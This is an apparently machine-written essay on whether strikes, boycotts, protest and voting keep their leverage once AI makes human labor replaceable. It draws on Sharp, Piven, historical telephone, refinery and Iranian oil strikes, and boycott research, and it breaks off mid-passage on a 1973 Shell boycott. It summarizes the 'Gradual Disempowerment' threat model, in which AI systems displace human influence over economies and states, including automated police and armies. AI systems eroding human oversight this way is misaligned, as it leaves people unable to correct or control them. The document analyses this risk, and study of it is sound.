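# Strikes, boycotts, protest and votes when production no longer needs human labor

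## Why refusing to cooperate gives people power

Strikes, consumer boycotts, civil disobedience, voting and mass protest are the main peaceful ways in which people without high office or much money put pressure on firms and governments. Workers on strike stop working, and consumers in a boycott stop buying. Civil disobedience is the open, nonviolent and deliberate breaking of a law or order to change a policy. Where people have the legal right to vote, they can remove a government at an election. A large enough protest can bring a city to a halt and leave police and soldiers to decide whether they are willing to clear the crowd. These methods differ in risk and legality, but all five rest on the idea that the people in charge need something that everyone else can refuse to supply.

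A target has a *dependence* on people when it needs something they can withhold, such as work, purchases, taxes, obedience or votes. People have *leverage* when they can make the target concede because refusing their demands would harm it more than conceding. A bakery whose bakers walk out has no bread to sell, so the bakers have leverage. If machines do the baking, the bakers can still walk out, but the bakery will still have bread to sell. AI could replace workers in a much wider range of work than earlier machines did, which raises the question of whether withholding purchases, taxes, obedience or votes would fail along with the strike.

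### Rulers, subjects and the people who clean the toilets

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who catalogued hundreds of methods of nonviolent action, gave the best-known version of the idea. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990), he argued that presidents and generals have no power of their own. Rulers draw it from six sources: authority (people's belief that they have the right to rule), the number of people who obey and help them, those people's skills and knowledge, habits of obedience and shared beliefs, material resources, and sanctions (the punishments they can impose). All six depend on other people. Even punishment requires someone to make the arrests, and the threat of it works only on those who fear it enough to go back to obeying. If enough people and institutions stop cooperating for long enough, a ruler has no more power than anyone else.

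Sharp argued that disobedience thwarts rulers in proportion to the number of people who disobey, the extent of the institutions that refuse to cooperate, and "the degree of the rulers' dependence upon them". Organizers can try to bring in more people and institutions, but they mostly can't control how much the rulers depend on them. Sharp spent little time on dependence because he thought all rulers depended heavily on the people they ruled. He did notice one harder case, a foreign occupier whose administrators and troops come largely from outside the country. He thought his account still applied there, though the pattern of the struggle would differ.

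Sharp also distinguished four ways a nonviolent campaign can succeed. Opponents may change their minds, which he thought happened only occasionally. They may become unable to keep fighting the resistance, or their organization may fall apart. Most often, they still disagree but grant some of the demands, because they calculate that they can't do better. He called this "accommodation", and it is leverage in the sense above, since the target gives in when it expects holding out to be worse.

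The sociologist Frances Fox Piven came to a similar idea by studying poor people's movements in the United States. In *Can Power from Below Change the World?*, Piven (2008) asked why people with no money, weapons or status ever win anything. Most theories of power list the resources that let one person impose their will on another, and they predict that people at the top will win because they hold most of those resources. That prediction is usually right. Piven explained the exceptions by proposing a second kind of power, which she called "interdependent power". Everyone who contributes to a cooperative arrangement, including people who clean toilets, mine coal or tend babies, has potential power over those who rely on the contribution. A landlord has power over his tenants because he owns the fields, but they also have power over him because the fields lie idle without their labor.

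In *The Power of Disruption* (2015), an interview with the political scientist Lorraine Minnite, Piven gave a more everyday example. If the nannies and maids of New York or London stop coming to work, the lawyers, accountants and managers who employ them may not be able to go to work either, so the effect spreads well beyond those households. Piven also described elections as a "constructed interdependence" between politicians and voters. A mine owner needs miners to dig coal, while a politician needs votes only because the law makes office depend on them. If machines dig the coal, the owner no longer needs miners, but the machines do not by themselves change the law on elections.

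Piven gave several reasons why interdependent power mostly goes unused. People have to recognize that others rely on them, which is hard when everyone around them thinks the employer's money is the contribution that counts. They have to organize. They usually have to break rules that exist partly to stop them from using this power, and to resist the influence of family, church or party. They also have to hold out without what they need from the other side, which for strikers means wages.

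Sharp and Piven differ most in which relationships they examine. Sharp divides society into rulers and subjects. In *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989), a review of the books in which Sharp set out the theory, the Australian social scientist Brian Martin argued that this leaves out too much, because capitalism, bureaucracy, patriarchy and technology do not divide neatly that way. In a bureaucracy, for example, nearly everyone has both a boss and subordinates. Martin's example most relevant to strikes is a factory whose employees could, in principle, walk out and set up production somewhere else. In practice, he wrote, someone else owns the new site, the police evict the workers, and the old company recruits replacements without much difficulty. The factory then runs as before, even though all the original workers have withdrawn their consent.

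Martin conceded that Sharp could fit such things into his list of sources, for instance by putting technology under material resources, but he thought they would always be an afterthought. He still judged Sharp's theory far more useful to activists than the structural theories he compared it with, because activists can apply it directly. That seems fair, but the factory example is the important part of the review for replaceable labor (human work whose withdrawal leaves output almost unchanged, because machines or other people do it). In that example, the workers' resolve matters less than whether the firm can replace them.

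Piven's account handles this better because it starts from who contributes what. Discussing how outsourcing replaces workers, she argued that an employer who moves production abroad depends less on workers at home but comes to depend on a long chain of workers elsewhere. The employer also depends on transport and communications that a few people can interrupt. She concluded that globalization had, if anything, increased the potential for power from below. This conclusion rests on her stated premise that dominant groups still need contributions from the people beneath them. Outsourcing fits that premise because the replacements are also people who can refuse to cooperate.

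### What firms and governments need

The needs in question are a short list, and each form of resistance works on one or more of them.

| What people supply | Who needs it | How people withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Firms, and governments as employers | Strikes |
| Purchases | Firms | Consumer boycotts |
| Taxes | Governments | Refusal to pay, a form of civil disobedience |
| Armed service and policing | Governments, and firms that rely on police protection | Draft refusal, and defection: refusal by soldiers, police or officials to carry out orders against protesters |
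| Votes | Elected governments | Voting for someone else |
| Undisturbed use of roads and sites | Firms and governments | Sit-ins, blockades and mass protest |

Mass protest is listed under roads and sites, but it often works through armed service too, since a crowd is most dangerous to a government when the police refuse to move it. People can block a road even if they have no job in which to withhold work. Piven pointed out that others count on even unemployed and idle people to follow the norms of civic life, which is why movements of the unemployed have sometimes won concessions.

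Whether a refusal gives leverage is partly a matter of arithmetic. For a stoppage of production, a simple version is:

loss = daily output × share stopped × days held

The target has a reason to concede when holding out would hurt it more than conceding. Suppose a firm produces $10 million worth of goods a day and faces a 30-day strike over demands that would cost it $50 million. If the strike stops 80% of output, the firm loses $240 million, so giving in is much cheaper. If machines and managers keep the plant running and the strike stops only 3% of output, the firm loses $9 million and does better to wait. The loss equals the cost of the demands when the strike stops one-sixth of output, about 17%. A longer strike can make up for stopping less output, but at 3% the strikers would have to stay out for 167 days before the loss passed $50 million, compared with less than a week at 80%.

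The share in the formula is the share of *output* that stops, which can differ greatly from the share of workers who leave. A chokepoint is a place in a production or supply system where a few people can stop much of the whole. A walkout there by 3% of the staff might stop 80% of production. Automation that removes most of the jobs but still leaves people running a chokepoint could make the remaining workers more powerful than before.

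The formula is crude. A firm that stops producing also saves on materials and wages, so its lost profit is smaller than the value of its lost output, and it may sell from stock or catch up afterwards. It may also expect to face the same demand again if it gives way once, in which case conceding costs more than the first $50 million. For a government, the formula has no natural unit, because leaders may care more about staying in office than about money. But all five methods still involve comparing what the target loses by refusing with what it loses by conceding, and the loss from refusing shrinks toward nothing as the target's need for cooperation does.

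### The argument that AI removes the need

The fullest statement of what would follow if machines removed these needs comes from six researchers concerned with the long-term risks of AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of human influence that requires no sudden takeover and no AI system that is trying to seize power. They use "aligned" for any system, an economy as much as a computer program, to the extent that it gives people what they want. The argument has six steps:

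1. Economies, governments and other large social systems are fairly well aligned with what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. Two things keep them aligned. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also rely on human labor and thought in order to run.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labor and thought, both the deliberate steering and the influence that comes from being needed grow weaker.
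4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one spreads. Economic power buys influence over policy, for example, and policy can then add to economic power.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes in any meaningful way, and may be unable to secure even their own subsistence.

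The argument depends mostly on the third step, which is more convincing for some forms of resistance than for others. It applies almost directly to strikes, because a union loses leverage when the employer has an AI system that can do the job. For boycotts, the argument also has to connect wages to spending. Kulveit and colleagues note that payments to labor make up around 60% of US GDP and consumer spending around 70%, and that most consumers have money to spend because they can do useful work. If wages disappear and nothing replaces them, households have less spending to withhold.

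Voting is the hardest case, since the argument is that it could lose power even if people still cast all the ballots. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections might well continue but would decide less. A government that collects little tax from ordinary people has less to lose by ignoring them or cutting back their rights. Politicians would rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. If police and armies were automated, there would be no officers or soldiers who could refuse to enforce an unpopular order. As existing evidence, Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and little from taxing their own people.

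Martin's defense of Sharp's theory also holds only as long as officials, soldiers and police are people. One critic had argued that modern states have gathered so much power into their own institutions that losing popular support would hardly affect them. Martin replied that this misread the theory, because those institutions consist of officials, soldiers and police whose consent the ruler also needs.

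Taxing the profits from AI to pay everyone an income would restore people's spending, and perhaps their power to boycott, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would also make citizens depend on the government for their living. Because the government would no longer depend on their taxes, it would have leverage over them.

The argument has a gap that its proponents partly admit. They write that the influence people have through being needed is hard to recognize "because we have never seen its absence", which also makes it hard to measure. Governments may answer to voters mainly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, or courts, parties and politicians' own wish to win may be enough to sustain the rules of elections once they are in place. Piven's description of the vote as a constructed dependence is compatible with either explanation because it doesn't specify what maintains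 that dependence.

### One plant or a whole economy

Workers can be replaceable in a single plant without being replaceable across an economy. When one employer learns to run without its staff, they lose their leverage over that employer, but they can still find other jobs, spend their wages and pay taxes. The other needs in the table are hardly affected. When machines can do nearly all work more cheaply than people can, there is no other employer to go to, and spending and tax payments shrink along with wages unless someone redistributes the income. Kulveit and colleagues describe this second situation. They argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic and left people to move into more complex work, whereas AI may compete across nearly the whole range of mental work at once. A failed strike at an automated plant is therefore good evidence about strikes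 but rather weak evidence about elections.

Human labor had not been replaced across the economy by late 2026, at least in the United States. In October, 163.6 million Americans had jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). That was 59.3% of the civilian population aged 16 and over, a share that had shown little net change since January. The total does not show which groups of workers could halt production by leaving. In November, payrolls fell by 6,000, as Xinhua reported in *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment also fell, to 4%, while the labor force shrank by 178,000.

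Partial replacement may show up more in jobs that are never created than in layoffs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported an estimate that the United States had about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, with AI as one possible cause. Recent graduates should feel such a change early, but *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in their unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Even if AI accounted for all 1.5 million missing jobs, that would equal about 1% of US employment.

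## Strikes in plants that keep running

Workers have often gone on strike in plants that kept running without them, and the results give a fair idea of what a strike can still win when it doesn't stop production. Some of the best cases come from the American telephone and oil industries, which automated much of their work decades before AI but had large unions that still went on strike.

### Where strikers get their power

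In *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (2000), the American sociologist Erik Olin Wright distinguished structural power, which workers have because of their place in the economy, from associational power, which they gain by organizing in unions and parties. Beverly Silver, who studied more than a century of labor unrest in *Forces of Labor* (2003), divided structural power into two kinds. Workers have "marketplace bargaining power" when an employer would struggle to replace them, for example because few people have their skills or unemployment is low. They have "workplace bargaining power" when they work at a chokepoint. In 1996, for example, about 3,000 workers at two General Motors brake plants in Dayton, Ohio, struck for 17 days and halted most of the company's North American assembly plants.

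Automation most weakens the bargaining power that workers get from scarce skills, which they lose once a machine can do the same job. It also weakens unions, which collect less in dues and put fewer people on a picket line as their membership shrinks. The staff who remain are often managers and engineers who never belonged to the union.

Workers' position in production can still give them leverage after automation, because a chokepoint can remain even when fewer people work at it. Ten technicians can agree on a strike more easily than a thousand dockworkers, but an employer who needs only ten substitutes can train them in advance. Workers at a chokepoint have leverage only while nobody else is able and willing to do their jobs.

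### The telephone strikes of 1968 and 1983

In 1968 American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) ran most of the country's phone service through a group of companies known as the Bell System. That April, 257,000 of its employees began the first nationwide telephone strike in 21 years, which lasted 34 days, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Analysis of Work Stoppages, 1968*. The phones mostly kept working. Time's *Telephones* reported only minor breakdowns and described a union negotiator in New York dialing his president in Washington directly. In Arizona, nonunion staff filled about two-thirds of the strikers' jobs and supervisors filled the rest, the Arizona Daily Star reported. But in Washington, striking switchboard operators disrupted long-distance calls and requests for information, according to the DC1968 Project, a local history site. Both accounts could be true if callers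 who dialed direct noticed little and callers who needed an operator had to wait.

The strikers still won raises, and the largest went to workers whom machines could not yet replace. Craft workers at the top two levels got $12 more a week in the first year and $6 more in each of the next two. Operators and clerical staff got $4 to $8 more a week in the first year and $3.50 more in each of the next two. This difference fits Silver's idea of marketplace power, although craft workers probably earned more to begin with, so the gap would be smaller in percentage terms.

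Staying out longer seems to have gained workers little. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded a separate strike by 25,000 workers at Illinois Bell that lasted 138 days, about four times as long. Their highest raises were $28.50 a week over three years, compared with $24 in the national settlement.

The union recognized the problem, and in 1971–72 it had a committee on "How to Conduct An Effective Strike in an Automated Industry", whose handbook survives in an archive at NYU Libraries. During the same period, 38,000 New York Telephone employees struck for more than seven months against the wishes of their national union and lost, as one of them recalled in *Work & Technology in Telephone*, published in Dissent.

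By August 1983, when about 675,000 telephone workers walked out for 22 days, the system was handling 561 million calls a day with fewer employees than ever, according to Time's *A trend-setting settlement*. Machines did 97% of the work of basic phone service, and AT&T had some 250,000 managers who could fill in, according to *The Line You Have Reached... Disconnect It!* (Cabins, 2010), a radical critique of the strike that first appeared in 1983. Directly dialed calls went through, but callers waited longer for operators and directory assistance, and repairs and installations fell behind.

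The strikers improved on AT&T's offer, although on these numbers they should have won almost nothing. Before the walkout AT&T had offered senior employees a 3.5% raise in the first year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Union officials consider new phone company offer* (1983). The final contract gave 5.5% in the first year, then 1.5% plus a cost-of-living adjustment in each of the next two. The company also dropped its demand that workers pay more of their medical insurance. It did not guarantee anyone's job, but it provided retraining, early retirement and three years' protection against pay cuts for people whom new technology or the coming breakup pushed into lower-level work.

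Three explanations for these gains have some support. The federal government had forced AT&T to split up on January 1, 1984, and the company needed an enormous amount of clerical work done before then. Cabins argued that the striking typists, file clerks and data processors did far more damage than the operators, although the public never saw it. He also reported that AT&T wanted peace during the breakup, while some of the regional companies wanted to hold out for concessions. If he was right, the strikers had leverage that existed only for the few months before the breakup.

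Another explanation is that the machines could carry calls but needed people to repair them. Managers were already working 12-hour shifts when Hurricane Alicia hit Texas on August 18. APWU's *Three Unions Successfully Strike AT&T; Solidarity Wins Newspaper Strike* (2025), a history column from the postal workers' union, credits the resulting damage and delays with forcing AT&T to listen. AT&T made its first new offer of the strike two days after the storm, which fits the union's account but doesn't prove it. Cabins gave some of the credit to sabotage and counted perhaps a thousand incidents, but he offered no evidence from the company's side.

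AT&T could also afford to be generous. The Christian Science Monitor's *Automation turns job security into major union battle cry* put the cost of the training program at $36 million, and Cabins put it at $31 million, either of which is about half of one percent of AT&T's $7.2 billion profit from the year before. The Monitor article also quoted the labor economist Audrey Freedman on the longer pattern in American bargaining: "unions appeal for job security and the company responds in terms of pay."

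By the time AT&T's workers struck again in 1986, automation had further reduced the need for operators. Only about 10% of its 33 million daily long-distance calls needed one, a company spokesman told The Harvard Crimson.

### Refineries run by supervisors

A small crew can run a refinery more easily than a phone company. Oil flows through it continuously, and a few people in a control room can watch dozens of units. Engineers and supervisors often know the equipment well enough to take over, at least for a while.

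In 1969, members of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers struck Standard Oil's refinery in Richmond, California, as part of a national walkout by about 60,000 people. The company brought in replacements at night and housed them inside the plant so that they wouldn't have to cross the picket line, the underground newspaper Fifth Estate reported. Accounts of the result disagree. An activist writing in New Left Review called it a victory. The refinery workers went back after eight weeks with an average raise of 58 cents over two years, compared with the company's first offer of 38 cents and the union's demand for 72. They also stopped the company from firing three militant pickets outright and sent those cases to arbitration.

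Progressive Labor's *1969 Richmond Oil Strike* (1970), written by a student who had joined the picket lines, called the strike a failure. It put automated equipment first among the reasons, because the equipment let a few strikebreakers keep up production. According to the student, the strikers dropped their demands on automation and on the hiring of Black workers. Staff at Chevron Chemical, a Standard Oil subsidiary on the same site, went back to work without a contract.

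The two accounts disagree partly because they were written at different times and with different workers in mind. The hopeful one described the refinery settlement while the Chevron strike was still going on, and the gloomy one came more than a year later and included the Chevron defeat. They also differ on how the strike ended. *New Left Review* described a vote to return, whereas *Progressive Labor* described a narrow vote to stay out, which the losing minority ignored. Their wage figures are compatible, so the safest reading is that refinery workers got a real raise from a plant that never stopped and gained nothing on automation.

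In January 1980 the same union went on strike again, with 60,000 workers, mainly over wages and company-paid health care. Most of the 100 companies involved said they could operate with supervisors, according to the World Socialist Web Site. Three refineries shut down: Gulf's in Toledo, Ohio, and Husky's in Cheyenne and Cody, Wyoming. In New Jersey, strikers who loaded gasoline at a BP terminal, the largest supplier of unleaded gasoline in the Northeast, blocked every tanker truck there. After a little over three months, the workers won raises of about 10% a year and their first dental plan. Gulf had offered 9% near the start, and inflation that year was 13.5%, so their pay still fell behind prices.

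Supervisors kept three Mobil refineries running during a 1988 strike, the Los Angeles Times reported in *2,000 Mobil Refinery Workers Walk Out in Three-State Strike*, but using a substitute crew can reduce a refinery's output. When another national strike looked likely in 1996, Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. refinery strikes likely as OCAW, industry contract impasse continues* expected some refiners to process less oil while nonunion staff stood in. Refineries had recently been running at more than 90% of capacity, so other plants had little room to make up the difference.

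The 2015 strike began with 3,800 workers, according to In These Times' *In 3,800-Worker Strike, the Ghost of Tony Mazzocchi Still Haunts Big Oil*, and spread to plants with about a fifth of US refining capacity. Nearly all the plants kept operating with managers and other replacements. The exception was Tesoro's refinery in Martinez, California, where half the plant was already down for maintenance and the company closed the rest. The Lincoln Daily News reported that state inspectors in Kentucky and California looked into the training of replacement operators. The national agreement that March gave raises of around 3% a year and some new language on staffing and fatigue. By then the most effective threat may have been the risk of an accident. A company can tolerate that risk for weeks, but it worries regulators and neighbors as well as owners. The union had already sought allies with similar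 concerns in its 1973 strike against Shell.

### Coal, oil and the Iranian exception

The political theorist Timothy Mitchell argued in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that coal helped create modern democracy because it gave ordinary workers the power to shut down whole industrial economies. Large numbers of miners, railwaymen and dockers moved coal along a few fixed routes. When they struck together, factories and power stations ran short of fuel, and governments had to listen to their demands for the vote, pensions, an eight-hour day and the right to form unions.

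Mitchell argues that oil weakened this power. It takes fewer workers per unit of energy, and they work above ground. Pumps and pipelines replace the men who dug and carried coal, and a tanker can change course if one port is on strike. In *Fueling the Neoliberal Turn*, a sympathetic essay on Mitchell's book, Smith-Nonini and Nonini compare coal's few branching supply lines with oil's redundant networks, which can bypass a stoppage. Mitchell said in an interview with his university, Columbia, that the fluidity of oil "makes it much more difficult for people to build power." He also argued that US postwar aid to Europe promoted oil partly to weaken the coal miners.

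In *Mazen Labban on Timothy Mitchell's "Carbon Democracy"*, the geographer Labban objected that Mitchell chose his strikes selectively, playing down the American oil strikes of 1945–46 and leaving out the Mexican strikes of the 1930s, which led to the nationalization of the country's oil. Labban also found it contradictory that Mitchell thought oil's pipes and pumps gave workers little power to disrupt supply, yet described governments and oil companies using the same equipment to withhold oil very effectively. By Mitchell's own account, when strikes in the Middle East failed, companies and governments had made political choices to use violence, hire temporary workers and reroute a pipeline, which explain the failures more than the physical properties of oil do.

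Labban also faults Mitchell for giving too little credit to organization and ideas, as does the more sympathetic essay. Workers also won the vote and welfare states through parties, newspapers and local government. In Wright's terms, Mitchell explained almost everything by position and very little by association. The part of his argument that holds up best is the narrower claim that employers and governments can redesign an industry so that fewer people can stop it, and that they have good reason to do so after a damaging strike.

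Iran's experience suggests that a small workforce can have considerable power. In the autumn of 1978, as protests against the Shah spread, Iranian oil workers began to strike. The industry employed a few tens of thousands of people in a country of about 36 million. Output fell from nearly 6 million barrels a day to less than 1.5 million by early November. The Shah appointed a military government, troops occupied oil installations, and many strikers went back under threat of dismissal or arrest. Production recovered for a few weeks. In December the workers walked out again, and by the end of the month Iran had stopped exporting oil and was short of fuel at home. The Shah left the country in January 1979, and the monarchy fell in February.

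These workers had advantages that the Richmond strikers lacked. White-collar staff joined the strike, so the government couldn't put supervisors in the control rooms, and the soldiers guarding the oil fields didn't know how to run them. Standard Oil could also sell gasoline from other refineries, while the Iranian state had no other source of income as large as its oil exports. The strikers were also part of a revolution that brought millions of people into the streets, so nobody can say how much the strike contributed to the Shah's fall. Still, the case suggests that the number of workers matters less than whether anyone else can and will do their work. If software could have run the fields, the Shah would have needed far fewer people to stay loyal.

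The workers' leverage did not last. Within a few years, the new Islamic Republic dissolved the councils they had set up during the revolution.

### What strikes win now

The economists Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers found in *Economic Outcomes of Strikers in an Era of Weak Unions* that American workers' pay typically rose after they went on strike before the 1980s, but found no such gain on average in the decades since. Automation is only one possible reason. In 1981 President Reagan fired and replaced about 12,000 striking air traffic controllers, and the socialist magazine *Against the Current* (2006) describes the rest of the decade as a run of lost strikes. The study's average also leaves out raises that employers gave to avoid a strike.

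Some recent strikes have done much better. In 2024 about 33,000 machinists at Boeing turned down a 25% raise over four years, stayed out for 53 days and got 38%. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts struck for three days that October and raised their employers' offer from nearly 50% over six years to about 62%. The strikes kept Boeing from building most of its airliners and left container ships waiting outside ports from Maine to Texas. These are two of the best-known wins from a period of low unemployment, so they don't overturn the average, but they suggest that strikes still win better terms where they stop production.

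### Who could stop an automated economy

If machines did most office work, driving and factory work, but people still built and maintained the machines, several groups would be in a similar position to the brake workers in Dayton. The timings below are rough judgments.

| Workers | What a strike would stop | How soon it would hurt | How employers could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-grid operators and line crews | Electricity for everything else | Minutes to days | Supervisors, automatic controls, laws against the strike |
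| Technicians in data centers and factories | Repairs, so that output falls as faults build up | Weeks to months | Spare machines, contractors, eventually repair robots |
| Chip-plant staff | New chips, while installed ones keep working | Months | Stockpiles, plants in other countries |
| Construction workers | New data centers, power plants and factories | Months to years | Nonunion crews, prefabricated parts, building elsewhere |

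The technicians' case resembles the telephone strikes. If an unattended plant lost 0.2% of its capacity each day, nobody would notice in the first week, but it would be down 6% after a month and 18% after three. Technicians would therefore need savings or a strike fund to last until the faults mattered, though a storm or a software failure could shorten the wait.

Construction workers have less control over facilities that are already built, but their skills can be scarce when many projects compete for them. In 1968, contractors in Michigan complained that strikers could find work at nearby sites outside the dispute. In response, so many employers locked out their own workers that about 95% of the state's construction stopped. AI companies would be vulnerable to the same problem while they were racing to add computing power.

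Governments also intervene in strikes at chokepoints. Of the 5,045 strikes in the United States in 1968, the Bureau of Labor Statistics listed only two that the government considered serious enough for emergency action, both in transportation. In December 2022 Congress imposed a contract on railroad workers to prevent a national strike. The air traffic controllers had scarce skills as well as a chokepoint, and the government still broke their strike with supervisors, military controllers and people who had stayed at work. The more of an economy a small group could shut down, the stronger the case for banning its strikes would look to everyone else.

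How long such groups would keep their power depends mostly on when robots can do skilled repair and construction in messy places, which no one can reliably predict. Employers would have good reason to automate the chokepoints first or build a second route around them.

Even before then, a company might be able to buy off the remaining workers cheaply. Giving 2,000 technicians an extra $200,000 a year each would cost $400 million, which a very large firm could pay out of profits without conceding anything to anyone else. The workers' leverage would help the wider public only if they were willing to strike for more than their own pay.

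### Using leverage before it goes

If workers' leverage is going to shrink, it makes sense for them to use it to win rules that will outlast it. A raise is worth less once the job disappears, but a guaranteed income or a limit on new machinery could still protect workers after they lose the power to bargain for one.

East and Gulf Coast dockworkers went on strike in 1968, when shipping containers were about to eliminate much of the work of loading and unloading ships by hand but employers still needed them. About 46,000 dockworkers struck for 116 days, by the Bureau's count. They won guaranteed annual incomes in some ports, improvements to existing guarantees in others, and limits on the use of containers. Containers took over anyway, and a federal shipping regulator struck down the limits in the late 1980s, after roughly two decades. That is a decent result for people whose jobs were disappearing,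 but it also shows that workers can lose protections won in a private contract if the law doesn't support them.

More recent contracts have similar limits. Hollywood writers won restrictions on studios' use of AI after a 148-day strike in 2023, in a contract that ran for about three years. The dockworkers' current agreement prohibits fully automated terminals, but only until 2030. Workers have to defend such clauses each time a contract expires, with whatever leverage they still have. A law can last longer and also covers people who have no union.

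Workers also tend to want job security most when they are least able to get it. Of the 5,045 strikes in 1968, only nine were mainly about new machinery or other technology. The Bureau suggested that strikes over job security were few because employment was high. In 1983 the management professor Hervey Juris told The Christian Science Monitor that from 1963 to the mid-1970s employers had worried about workers leaving. Unions could have asked for the most in those years, but Juris said job security had not been an issue at all.

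In *Automation and its Discontents*, the philosophers Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred (2025) propose using unemployment caused by automation to build support for a worldwide ban on research into advanced AI. They think humanity may need a lasting ban to survive. Three other philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, had suggested letting AI accidents happen and using them to build support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that a useful accident might never come, that companies could dismiss a small one as a fixable glitch, and that letting people be harmed this way is hard to defend. Sudden, widespread job losses, they argue, would be hard to explain away and would anger people who have never thought about AI risk. Unions could then organize across borders and demand that governments sign and enforce the ban.

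Sterri and Skjelbred's plan depends on jobs disappearing quickly. If the losses are slow, they argue, governments can calm people with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for failing to retrain. They accept the uncomfortable implication that supporters of a ban might have to speed up automation for a time and oppose measures that soften it, such as taxes on AI or a universal basic income.

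Sterri and Skjelbred take several objections seriously. Unemployed experts might be more willing to misuse AI, mass unemployment might bring authoritarians to power, and rising tension between countries might make war more likely. They answer that slowing automation would be hard without an obvious threat to workers, and would let research continue, so that much more capable systems could arrive all at once later. To the objection that dangerous AI could arrive before mass unemployment, they reply that investors will want profitable products first, so automation should come early. They also admit that a movement that helped cause automation can't credibly lead workers against it, and that the plan might fail if the public found out about it.

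The proposal is weakest on what workers would ask for. Sterri and Skjelbred want to ban research, but workers lose their jobs when firms deploy AI. When earlier machines threatened their jobs, the telephone workers settled for raises, retraining and pay protection, and the dockworkers for raises, guaranteed incomes and limits on containers. A government facing angry workers would probably offer similar things, because they would cost less than giving up advanced AI. The estimated shortfall of white-collar jobs in the United States also looks more like the slow case than the fast one, since it came mostly from people employers never hired. The plan also gives up the strike, because by the time job losses were bad enough to unite workers behind a ban, many would have no job to walk out of and would have to rely on votes and protest.

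## Consumer boycotts and where buyers' money comes from

People who have no job to strike from can still boycott, as long as they have money to spend. Joining a boycott also requires less sacrifice than striking, because a striker gives up wages while a driver who avoids one brand of gasoline can usually buy another nearby. But a single buyer matters very little to a large firm, so a boycott needs a great many participants or some other way to do damage.

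### Lost sales and bad press

A boycott can reduce a firm's sales or damage its reputation. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, used "market disruption" for anything that stops a firm from earning or using money in its markets, and "mediated disruption" for harm that reaches the firm through a third party, usually the press.

King, a management professor at Northwestern University, studied newspaper reports of American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 in *A political mediation model of corporate response to social movement activism* (2008). He found that companies were more likely to concede when the press covered the boycott heavily, especially if their reputation or sales had already suffered. About 25% of the boycotted firms conceded, according to a summary from the Scholars Strategy Network. The share for boycotts in general is probably lower, because the study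 included only boycotts that had made the newspapers.

Some of the concessions came too quickly for lost sales to explain them. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition called a boycott of Toyota over an advertisement showing a Black man with a gold Toyota logo in his tooth. Toyota soon withdrew the advertisement and said it would raise its minority-spending budget by 35%.

In the 2011 study, King compared companies' stock prices with the prices he would have expected without a boycott. On average, the price fell 0.46% below that level when activists announced a boycott. Big companies lost more, while companies with plenty of cash or a high place in *Fortune*'s reputation ranking lost less. Having a large membership, holding a demonstration or signing up a celebrity made no detectable difference to this initial fall.

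Boycotts by large organizations got more than ten times as much follow-up coverage as boycotts by informal groups, and a celebrity's support nearly quadrupled it. This coverage seemed to hurt stock prices. On days when a boycott was back in the news, the company's stock did worse by about 0.63% for every article that had already appeared. Companies near the top of the *Fortune* ranking, which had been safer at the start, also attracted the most coverage. But newspapers may have written more about the worst scandals, and investors might have sold those stocks even without the coverage. Stock prices also reflect investors' expectations, which can differ from what customers do.

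The typical boycott has little effect on sales revenue, King said in *Do Boycotts Work?*, a 2017 article from the Institute for Policy Research at Northwestern, his university. He said that people shop out of habit, even at companies they denounce, and that those who join a boycott may never have been customers, giving the example of animal-rights activists boycotting KFC. He also suspected that boycotts had become so common that a company might do best to wait for media attention to pass.

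Studies of actual purchases have found more mixed results. In early 2003 many Americans called for a boycott of French wine because France opposed the invasion of Iraq. Chavis and Leslie (2009), in *Consumer Boycotts*, estimated that weekly sales were 26% lower at the boycott's peak and 13% lower over six months. Ashenfelter, Ciccarella and Shatz (2007), in *French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of 2003*, found no effect. They pointed out that Americans buy a lot of French wine for the winter holidays, so sales drop early every year. The disagreement is a good reason to distrust any boycott figure that only compares sales before and after.

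A 2011 boycott of cottage cheese in Israel, organized on Facebook after a steep rise in its price, had a clearer result. *Consumers' Activism* (Hendel, Lach and Spiegel, 2017) estimates that demand at the start would have been 30% higher without the boycott. Prices fell at once and were still low more than six years later. The paper suggests that lost sales explain only part of this, because the dairies also feared price controls, lawsuits and boycotts of their other products.

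### The Shell boycott of 1973

In 1973 the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers (OCAW) used a boycott to make up for a strike that could not stop production. The union had faced this problem a decade earlier, when Shell brought struck refineries back to nearly full output with half the usual staff, according to the historian Priest (2018) in *Cat Crackers and Picket Lines*.

This time the dispute was about health and safety. The union wanted a joint committee of workers and managers at each plant, paid time for its worker members, and the right to bring in independent inspectors. It also wanted company records on illness and death, and yearly medical exams paid for by Shell. Twelve other large oil companies had agreed to joint committees, according to *Our Lives Are at Stake* (Weisberg and Erlandson, 1973), an account from a union local in Washington State. Shell refused. The proposal could have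 let an outside arbitrator decide how many people a unit needed to run safely, and Shell said the real aim was to make it employ more workers than it needed.

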